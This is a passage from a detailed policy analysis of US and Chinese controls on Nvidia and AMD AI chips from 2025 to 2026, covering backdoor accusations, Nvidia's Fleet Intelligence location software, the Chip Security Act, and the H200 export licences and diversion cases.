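An Nvidia spokesperson replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). This clearly answered the question about backdoors, but the CAC had also asked about vulnerabilities, which Nvidia's products have, as nearly all complex products do. Two weeks earlier, the security firm Wiz had described a flaw in Nvidia software that let a customer on a shared AI server take over the whole machine. Nvidia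 had fixed it. An inspector who finds such a flaw cannot always tell whether it is an accident or a backdoor disguised as one.

The next day a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. News outlets around the world attributed it to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Media Project pointed out that it had appeared only on a social-media account belonging to the paper, under the name of a young commentator who invited readers to comment. It considered the piece an attempt to make Nvidia squirm, not a formal statement of the leadership's view. The CAC did not publish a standard for such proofs.

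In August Nvidia published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, responding to proposals from Washington to require kill switches and suspicion from Beijing that they already existed. Nvidia argued that a kill switch in hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and owners could not remove. It distinguished this from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone-finding feature.

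Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the NSA developed and the US government introduced in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the phone sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the chip's key, recover the key for the call and listen in.

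The receiving phone accepted a call only if the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the check was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. At 38 milliseconds per attempt, Blaze's equipment needed about 42 minutes on average to find a fake block that passed. The two parties could then use the chip's strong encryption, and the police could not recover the key.

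Nvidia cited Clipper to show that official access weakens security, and a store of everyone's keys would indeed have attracted attackers. But Clipper's best-known flaw let the phone's owner thwart police access, so it is at least as good an example of how an owner can defeat a control inside a chip. The comparison also fits an operating licence that a regulator can refuse to renew better than it fits a timed location reply, because only the licence gives an outsider power over the owner's device.

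Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, also cited a 1992 US surveillance initiative along with the May 2025 bill, according to Tech Edition (2025). The initiative was probably Clipper, which grew out of the US government's reaction to an encrypted phone that AT&T announced in 1992. The account also said that a hardware backdoor could make remote shutdown possible, as The Sun Malaysia reported. This is true of almost any chip, so it is a reason to inspect the H20 but not evidence that the H20 has a backdoor.

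### What could show that a backdoor is absent

Even a true denial from Nvidia could not prove that its chips had no backdoor. A company hiding a backdoor would also deny it, and Nvidia's managers might not know about one planted by a rogue engineer. Someone could also tamper with a server after it left the factory. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden describes staff intercepting network equipment in transit and fitting it with implants, much as US agents later hid trackers in AI servers. A future US law could also force Nvidia to add a backdoor through a firmware update, since its chips accept updates that Nvidia signs.

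Testing a chip from the outside has limits too. If a chip were designed to shut down when it received one particular 128-bit number, a laboratory testing a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Chinese operators could block most remote signals without Nvidia's help by cutting a data centre off from the internet. But a timer could still trigger a hidden function, and so could a signal inside data that the chip has to process, such as a question to a chatbot.

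Inspectors would learn more from the design. They could read the code that describes the circuits and look for functions without a stated purpose, then check that the factory had built what the code describes. In a 2023 study, researchers in Bochum, Germany, tried the second step on four much simpler chips. They photographed the circuits with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with design files they had altered in 40 places to imitate tampering. They found 37 of the 40 differences, and the three they missed were all in the most modern chip, made with a 28-nanometre process. The H100, from the same generation as the H20, has much finer features and about 80 billion transistors.

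This kind of examination destroys the sample, so inspectors have to assume the other chips are the same. It can also reveal only what the factory added. A backdoor put in by Nvidia's own designers would also appear in the design files, and someone reading those files would have to recognise it.

Firmware is easier to check if inspectors can rebuild it from source code, which British inspectors could not do with Huawei's. Nvidia published part of its Linux driver's source code in 2022, but it kept supplying the firmware that runs on the GPU as a compiled, signed file, so outsiders could not rebuild that firmware themselves.

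American companies had given Beijing this sort of access before. Microsoft agreed in 2003 to let Chinese officials read Windows source code. The government still barred Windows 8 from its computers in 2014, and in 2016 Microsoft opened a centre in Beijing where officials could read the code.

Nvidia sent the Chinese government a response but has not made it public. Huang told reporters in August that he hoped the response would be "sufficient", according to Fortune (2025). In its blog post, Nvidia endorsed "independent validation" as a principle, but it did not name a laboratory or cite a report on the H20. The CAC did not announce an inspection or a verdict on Nvidia's documents.

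A full design review would have been the best evidence Nvidia could have offered Beijing, but it would have been hard to arrange. Nvidia would have had to show its most valuable designs to a government that supports its Chinese rivals. It would probably also have needed a US licence, because US export controls cover the technology behind advanced chips as well as the chips themselves.

No technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20 is known to have appeared since. That is some evidence against a backdoor, because Chinese companies already owned many H20s and China has capable laboratories. It is not conclusive, since an intelligence agency that found a backdoor might keep it secret and study it.

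### From discouraged orders to a ban by origin

In the weeks before 12 August 2025, the CAC and other Chinese agencies also called in Nvidia customers, including Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and smaller firms, according to *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. Officials asked the companies why they needed Nvidia's chips when they could buy from domestic suppliers. They also worried that the information Nvidia was collecting from buyers for US government review might contain data about the buyers' own clients. This security concern did not depend on a backdoor, because Washington needs customer records to find out who uses a chip, and Beijing does not want it to have them.

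Accounts differ on what officials ordered. Reuters' sources said that nobody had told the companies to stop buying H20s. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that notices to a range of firms discouraged use of the chip, most strongly for government and national security work. The Information reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases. Large companies hardly needed a formal order to hold off buying. Trivium China's *Tencent pauses H20 buys amid CAC scrutiny* (2025) reported that Tencent told investors on 13 August that it was waiting for clarity before buying. Nvidia responded that the H20 was not meant for military or government use and that China had never relied on American chips for government operations. In effect, it gave up the public sector to protect its commercial sales, which its finance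 chief put at up to $5 billion in a quarter if H20 sales could go ahead.

In mid-September the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing a second product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed this workstation chip, which can also do AI work, to stay within US limits. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Days earlier, Chinese officials had found that Nvidia had broken the conditions they set when it bought the network company Mellanox in 2020. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, noted that China had used antitrust cases before to show displeasure with US trade policy.

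In *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips*, Wu, Leng and Bradshaw (2025) linked the instruction to Beijing's efforts to build up its own industry. Tom's Hardware reported that officials believed chips from Huawei and Cambricon now performed about as well as those Nvidia could sell in China. This time the CAC published no security allegation about the chip.

By early November, new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two sources in a Reuters report, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide, but it could affect many projects because most Chinese data centres had received some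 state money. One private company had planned to use Nvidia chips in a project in the north-west, but the project stopped before construction began.

The guidance resembled section 889, the US ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment in federal procurement. The Chinese guidance applied to AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, and an excluded chip could not become eligible again by passing a test.

### Security and industrial policy

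A cautious government might have taken some of these steps without any proof of a backdoor. Chinese officials could not read the H20's firmware. They knew some American legislators wanted to control chips after sale, and the US government had just cut off H20 supplies for three months. It had also excluded Huawei on similar reasoning. The August guidance fits a security motive fairly well, since it was strongest for government and security work.

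Later measures fit a security explanation less well. The September instruction went to commercial technology companies, and the November guidance depended on who had funded a data centre, not on how sensitive its work was. The question of why a company doesn't buy Chinese chips is about industrial policy. MLex's *China presses tech giants to cut back on Nvidia chips* (2025) likewise interpreted the August meetings as part of a shift towards domestic suppliers, driven partly by mounting security concerns. Reuters thought the November guidance could widen the American lead in computing power, because developers were reluctant to give up Nvidia's software and US sanctions limited how many advanced chips China's factories could make.

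Under Beijing's own review rules, dependence on a supplier that a foreign government can cut off is a security risk, so helping Huawei replace Nvidia is a security measure. Beijing therefore does not have to choose between the two motives. Nvidia could not remove the risk of a cutoff with source code or laboratory reports, however convincing. Proof that the H20 had no backdoor might have eased the suspicions of July 2025, but it would probably not have prevented the restrictions of November.

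Many Chinese buyers did not act as if they feared a kill switch. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters later reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found over $3 billion in projects and equipment deals tied to restricted Nvidia chips. Some were only plans, but they included ventures backed by local governments.

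## December 2025 to July 2026: an optional tool and a dispute over a mandate

On 10 December 2025, just after a Reuters report revealed it, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in. US senators had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip in July. Nvidia presented the software as a service for data-centre operators, and by May 2026 it was generally available as Fleet Intelligence.

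### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Operators of large AI data centres need to monitor their chips anyway, because one overheating or misconfigured GPU can slow down a job that runs on thousands. Fleet Intelligence does this through an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server. According to Nvidia's launch post, it monitors power use, temperature, memory errors, the health of links between chips, and how busy each chip is. The agent also records the server's processor, disk and network use. It sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects health readings repeatedly, but collects a description of each machine only once or when it changes.

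Nvidia doesn't charge for the service. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN tried it before the general release. When Nvidia announced the software in December, it said the purpose was to keep chips running more of the time, and did not mention smuggling or export controls.

Fleet Intelligence also runs remote attestation once a day or when the customer asks, with another Nvidia service as the verifier. It supports attestation only for Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. For Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, it reports health data without attestation, although an H100 can attest through Nvidia's older software. This is a serious gap for export enforcement, since the 2,400 chips that smugglers moved out of Malaysia in 2024 were H100s.

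### How the software infers location

An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet-based services do. This is the same timed-reply method, with Nvidia's own servers as the landmarks. Nvidia planned to offer the software first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features for attestation, and was looking at options for older chips.

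The launch post for the finished service does not describe a timed check. It mentions location only in connection with "compute zones", groups of machines that the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. Customers can filter an inventory report by zone and download it, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. If customers assign the zones themselves, as this description suggests, a zone does not verify a machine's location. A company could enrol a server in a zone called Kuala Lumpur, ship it to Shenzhen, and leave the label unchanged. Nvidia may still time the replies in the background, but it has not published an accuracy or false-alarm rate for this check.

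### Who controls the software and who can inspect it

Customers decide whether to install the agent and can remove it later. They also manage the tokens that enrol each machine and set how long the service keeps their data. Nvidia's public code page for the agent lists an offline mode that writes the readings to local files. If a customer uses only that mode, the agent sends Nvidia no messages that Nvidia could time.

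Nvidia published the agent's source code under an open-source licence, so outside engineers can check its claim that the agent only reads data and does not change the server's settings. Nvidia also told Reuters that its servers could not write data back to the chip and that no feature in its GPUs let anyone disable them remotely. Engineers cannot confirm the last claim from the agent's code, because the relevant code would be in the GPU's closed firmware. Beijing's question in July 2025 was about the chip itself.

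Open code also lets a dishonest owner alter the agent to report false temperatures or workloads. The signed firmware measurements are much harder to fake, but Nvidia does not describe signatures for the other readings.

For Washington, the tool's main weakness is that a smuggler would not install the agent. If a buyer did install it and later shipped the server to China, the agent might stop reporting, but only the buyer and Nvidia could notice, and Nvidia, like other exporters, has a legal reason not to look too closely. For Chinese buyers, the problem would be that the tool gives an American company a continuous record of how many chips they have and how heavily they use them.

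AMD also publishes an open-source program, Device Metrics Exporter, that collects similar health data from its GPUs, and Google was reportedly already tracking the location of AI chips in its own data centres in 2025. Neither system lets a regulator or a buyer's government check where chips are.

### The chip industry's objections

Three months after Nvidia's announcement, the main trade association for American chip companies opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Nvidia and AMD are both members. The association argued that complex, costly and unproven features could damage foreign trust in American chips and hurt exports of the whole American "AI technology stack", meaning the chips, software and models that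 US companies sell together. It offered to work with Congress on other approaches but did not propose one.

The word "untested" was fair, since nobody had published a large test of location checks on AI chips. "Potentially infeasible" was harder to defend, because the association's best-known member had already demonstrated a location check privately. "On-chip" was misleading, because even the original bill allowed software, firmware, hardware and physical security measures.

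In 2025, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy had made the more specific technical argument that owners could easily fake the locations their devices report, and that timing methods were often unreliable for finding a precise position. Both points are correct, but an export official mostly needs to know whether a chip is in China, not its precise position.

The association gave no figure for the cost it was complaining about, that of building and running the security mechanisms, and the government's estimate leaves it out. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the cost to BIS at $12 million up to 2031, mostly for ten more employees at about $240,000 a year each. It expected private companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, but this covers only giving the government information when it asks. Nobody has a right to an export licence, so the budget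 office does not count the conditions of a licence, including the security mechanisms, as a mandate.

The argument about trust is better supported. Chinese regulators had already cited the American proposals when they summoned Nvidia. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, developed the argument in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He wrote that Chinese companies would market their chips as "tracking-free" and that friendly governments were already looking for alternatives to American software. He called these governments' concerns unfounded, so his argument was about how buyers would see a mandate, regardless of what it did to the chips.

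Flynn proposed giving BIS more money and staff instead. That would help with investigations, but a larger staff would still need a way to decide which of many thousands of chips to investigate. He also objected that the latest version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods", which might lead to companies reporting what their customers compute. This was a reasonable worry for a cloud company with foreign clients.

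### The committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published that afternoon, reports a voice vote. Both describe bipartisan support.

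Members had reasons to think the executive branch was comfortable with the Chip Security Act. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga, the sponsor, credited technical assistance from the administration and feedback from industry, and linked the bill to the White House's AI Action Plan. But such assistance did not commit the administration to supporting the bill. The White House had taken no public position by mid-July, and Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported in late August that the White House opposed it.

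The committee version kept the basic requirement for location verification before export. FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026) lists other provisions, including consultation with industry, a yearly comparison of American and foreign chips, and a clause against mechanisms that affect how a chip works. The full House had not voted on the bill by June.

### The supporters' case

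FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tougher policy on China, based its argument mainly on the scale of smuggling. It cited a Financial Times report that smugglers had taken more than $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. It said BIS could not keep up with smuggling on that scale without technology that helps companies detect and report diversion.

FDD Action also cited chips made by TSMC that investigators found inside a Huawei processor. A location check on exported Nvidia or AMD chips would not have caught this, because the problem was what a factory in Taiwan had made and for whom. A June 2026 version of the bill exempts companies that manufacture chips without designing them.

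In June, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes the companies, which include GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, as specialists in tracking shipments of sensitive technology. In the letter, the companies called the requirements "technically feasible" and predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" for chip makers. GeoComply's chief executive argued that proof of location would make officials confident enough to approve larger deals.

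NBC News pointed out that the signatories would probably benefit from a mandate. GeoComply, for instance, sells location checks to streaming and betting companies and could sell them to chip exporters. The letter could still be right about feasibility, since companies in this business know the technology. Its sales forecast is weaker because it depends on the US government relaxing its controls in return for better evidence, and the bill does not require the government to do so.

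Later that month, more than 20 national security experts and former officials asked Congress to add the bill and four other measures to the annual defence act. One of the four would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to American computing, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). Some of the bill's supporters therefore recognised that location checks would not cover rented chips.

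Dorsey argued most directly for a mandate, writing for the Heritage Foundation that Nvidia already offered an opt-in service and that only "a mandatory, standardized requirement to use it" was missing. But this underestimates how much the tool would have to change. To work as an export control, it would have to prevent owners from switching it off, include a timed check with a known error rate, support attestation on Hopper chips, and let someone other than Nvidia and the customer see the results. The bill would not have required Fleet Intelligence anyway, because it let companies use audits instead.

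Dorsey also argued that the bill protected privacy because companies would only have to detect and report diversion. But both the original bill and the June version let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each covered chip is and who is using it. That record would reveal much more about customers than a timed reply needs to.

### The June 2026 text

On 28 June, Huizenga offered a new version as an amendment to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). This version gave the Commerce Department more steps to complete before the requirement took effect.

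| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start assessing possible security mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations for comment |
| One year | Issue the final rule and impose the requirement |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Report on possible improvements |
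| Within two years of completing an assessment | May require the improvements |

The central requirement had also changed. The 2025 bill required verification of a chip's location. The June text requires reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that the department names. This requirement is easier to meet. An owner in Malaysia would not have to prove that a chip is in a particular building, and a quick reply to a landmark in Singapore could be enough to show that it is not in China.

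Like the August 2025 draft, the text accepts audits, company statements and timed replies. It also allows any other method that gives "significant confidence". The department can set different requirements for different regions and companies. It must work out how the rules would apply in countries that require data to stay within their borders. That would matter for a service like Fleet Intelligence, which sends data to Nvidia's cloud.

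The text gave foreign buyers some reassurance. Like the August 2025 draft, it neither directs nor forbids the department to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to the hardware. It also drops the phrase about verifying workloads, which had worried Flynn. But it calls for the department to look for mechanisms that detect whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, which could lead to checks on cloud customers.

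Two more provisions favor chip makers. The requirement applies only to the extent that it is consistent with the department's own recommendations, so officials who preferred audits could leave out timed replies. The department can also waive any requirement if it finds that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that existing powers cannot deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand.

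These changes made the bill easier for industry to accept and easier to defend on technical grounds. They also meant Congress could pass the Chip Security Act without causing anyone to deploy a new check. If the department accepted inspections and company statements everywhere, the government would get better paperwork and more visits, but smugglers had already evaded both kinds of check.

### The Senate's defence bill and Beijing's response

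In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report reposted on the senator's website, cited several sources who expected the Chip Security Act to be added to the Senate's version of the defence bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill propose together. The package would also include the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over AI chip exports to China and similar countries, and the MATCH Act, which aims to get allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

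This was a sign of broad support among senior senators, but it was not a vote on location verification. On 14 July, Democrats blocked the start of debate on the whole defence bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, so the act's prospects now depended partly on disputes unrelated to chips.

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quoted Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, as rejecting "negative content about China" in the defence bill and warning against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Liu was responding to all three measures together, two of which were about cutting off supplies. The quoted statement did not mention backdoors, trackers or the security of Nvidia's chips, although tracking proposals had been one of the stated reasons for summoning Nvidia a year earlier.

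### Foster's account and the reasons for the tool

The industry's claim that the requirements might be infeasible looked weaker in November 2026, when Foster gave an interview to MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

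Foster is one of the bill's sponsors, so his memory of an unrecorded conversation calls for some caution. It is plausible, though, because Nvidia had publicly confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software. It is less clear which measures Nvidia's staff thought were feasible. The bill accepted inspections and company statements as well as timed replies, and any large company can do the first two. An engineer who believes a timed check is possible also might not know how many honest customers would fail it.

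Foster also said he planned to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Such a licence could work as a kill switch, which foreign buyers had feared from the start. Foster had helped write the bill, so opponents who warned that location checks would lead to further controls could now cite his plan.

It is unclear whether Nvidia built the tool for its customers or for Congress. The health monitoring looks like a customer product, because operators need it and Nvidia assembled much of it from monitoring and attestation software it already had. Customers' need for location checks is less obvious, because a data-centre owner normally knows where its servers are. A cloud company with many sites might still want to check its inventory automatically, and even Flynn accepted that there were "valid commercial reasons" for location verification.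 But timing a chip's replies from outside is most useful to somebody who doubts the owner's word, such as a regulator, a lender or an exporter.

The dates also fit a response to political pressure. Nvidia demonstrated the location feature privately in the months before December 2025, after the bill and the AI Action Plan had appeared. Most likely, Nvidia was building a monitoring service anyway and pressure from Washington led it to add the location feature, or to add it sooner. The evidence is circumstantial, and Nvidia could have planned the feature before May 2025.

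Dated design documents or early code would help to settle the question, as would figures showing how many customers use the feature, or contracts in which customers asked for location checks. It would also help to know whether Nvidia gave its private demonstrations to customers or to officials. It is unclear why the launch post leaves out the timed check. Few customers may have wanted it, or Nvidia may not have wanted to advertise a location tracker while Beijing was deciding whether to let its chips in.

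## 2026: the H200 under two approvals

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China. Two days later, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software. According to JD Supra, the US government would take a 25 percent fee on the chip sales. Each sale also needed a BIS export licence and Beijing's permission to import, so the H200 shows what evidence each government would accept about the same chip.

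### What the US licence requires

BIS put the policy into its rule of 15 January 2026. The rule caps TPP at 21,000 and requires memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fall just under the limits, as it had with the H20.

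The exporter has to submit a certification with nine parts, which the table condenses.

| Subject | Evidence the exporter must supply |
|---|---|
| Performance | Its own figures, and a certificate from an independent US laboratory |
| Volume | Shipment data showing that exports to China are at most half of US sales of the same chip |
| US supply | Data showing that no American order will wait and no factory capacity will move to Chinese orders |
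| Forbidden users | Confirmation that no military or blacklisted party is involved or will get remote access |
| Customer screening | The buyer's description of how it vets its own customers |
| Remote users | The buyer's list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Trained models | Verification, through the buyer if necessary, that a cloud provider will not pass model weights to undisclosed users |
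| Site security | A description of the buyer's physical security |

Only the laboratory certificate has to come from someone with no stake in the sale. The buyer supplies most of the evidence about users and the exporter passes it to BIS, and both want the sale to go ahead. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certification, but did not say how.

The laboratory test is also narrower than the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in a press release, which described it as verifying the chip's "performance and security". The rule lists four measurements the laboratory must be able to confirm: processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's outside connections and the amount of memory in its package. Each must be "at or below" the exporter's figure. The test would detect a chip faster than Nvidia had declared, but not a hidden function.

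None of the conditions requires a location check after delivery, although Nvidia had shown by then that it could build one. The rule does not require a register of serial numbers either. For chips sold lawfully to China, a register would help more than a location check based on reply times, because an inspector who found an H200 in the wrong laboratory could trace it to the original buyer.

The volume limit is easier to check because BIS can compare two sets of shipment figures. Shipments to China are capped at half of US sales since the chip's launch, so a company that had sold a million H200s to American customers could send up to 500,000 to China.

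Testing in the United States also helped the government collect revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to enter the United States for the test and then leave again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds alongside the rule. The US government can therefore collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The rule gives only security and supply reasons for the conditions, but without the American test Nvidia could have shipped the chips straight from Asia and owed no tariff.

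BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take 17 minutes per application, or 28.3 hours in total. The estimate excludes officials' review time, but 17 minutes is still strikingly little for an applicant to complete a certification with nine parts.

### Licences granted by May

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some export licence data, which is normally secret. According to committee documents, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter.

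The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), Nvidia received permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD received permission for four sales of 75,000 chips each, to DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Subtracting AMD's 300,000 chips from the exact total of 879,868 leaves 579,868, the number of H200s given in Mark's *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (2026).

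The tables, dated 11 May, listed the chips as "Approved, not shipped". To ship all 579,868 under the volume limit, Nvidia would first have had to sell about 1.16 million H200s to American customers.

Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The H200 rule excludes parties on BIS's own blacklist (the Entity List) and anyone who meets BIS's separate definition of a military end user, but it doesn't use the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon can therefore list a company as an alleged military company while BIS licenses it to buy 75,000 AI chips, without either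 agency breaking its own rules.

Federal agencies may not buy ZTE's network equipment, but the US government cleared the company to buy H200s in July 2026, according to *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026).

Officials may also have rushed the approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter as saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on the same report, adds that in some cases he did so over other agencies' objections. The sources are anonymous, but their claim would help explain what journalists found when they visited two of the approved companies.

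### The empty offices

In November 2026 New York Times reporters visited the registered address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that BIS had approved to assemble H200s into servers. They found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing. The building's directory did not list the company and the park's managers had no record of it (summarised in Times of AI's *NYT*, 2026). In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at the address of Maginfra, another approved company, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

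An empty registered office is fairly weak evidence by itself, since many small Chinese companies register at one address and work at another. The ownership records are more worrying because two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road and its founder. BIS blacklisted Wise Road, a private equity firm, in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road, but no government has confirmed this. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) notes that nobody has reported how many chips New Matrix was allowed to handle.

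The wording of the rule may have made this easier to miss. The conditions on site security and customer screening apply to the final buyer, so if New Matrix was only assembling for someone else's order, nobody had to describe its premises. The ban on blacklisted parties covers everyone in the transaction, but sharing owners with a blacklisted firm does not put a company on the blacklist. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Even if the rule had been in force, it might not have covered New Matrix, whose known links are through individual owners.

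BIS can't easily inspect sites in China, because it needs the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation. But a search of Chinese company records would have turned up the shared owners, as it did for the reporters. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, said she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough due diligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. BIS replied that it reviews every application carefully, and pointed to $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement officers hired in 2026. Those measures punish violations after they happen, so they don't address the doubts about what officials knew before they approved New Matrix.

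### Two H200s in Xi'an

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2001 and tightened the restrictions in 2019. Its website nonetheless has a procurement record, dated 21 October 2026, for two H200s at 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the chips were for the university's management school and that the seller was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known local company.

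EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) cautions that two chips are far too few to train a large model and that the record doesn't confirm they arrived. The record also doesn't show where they came from. They could have been smuggled, or diverted from a licensed shipment, since the first licensed H200s reached China that August. With a register of serial numbers, anyone who could read the labels could tell which.

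In January 2026 the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each to rent a server with eight H200s for fine-tuning AI models. In May the House tables still listed the approved chips as not shipped. The servers therefore almost certainly either held chips that had reached a Chinese supplier outside the new licences or were running in another country. In either case, the H200 rule's customer screening never applied to these chips, so this was not a failure of that screening.

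Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found the same pattern elsewhere. Shenzhen University bought three H100s for 769,800 yuan in September. Beihang University, which has close ties to the aerospace and defence industries, bought four A800s in April. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences could rent an H800 for 10 yuan an hour. Nvidia's spokesman told the New York Times that it "makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology", but several of these organisations had close links to China's defence industry and bought or rented the chips.

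Renting complicates the argument that the licences help American security mainly by showing officials who the buyers are. The House tables show who applied and how many chips each buyer wanted, which nobody knows about smuggled chips. But a blacklisted university that can rent H200s by the month has little reason to appear in a licence application.

### Beijing's import decisions

By mid-January, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was saying that Beijing was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, and had also cleared DeepSeek. The clearances came with conditions that the state planning agency was still working out.

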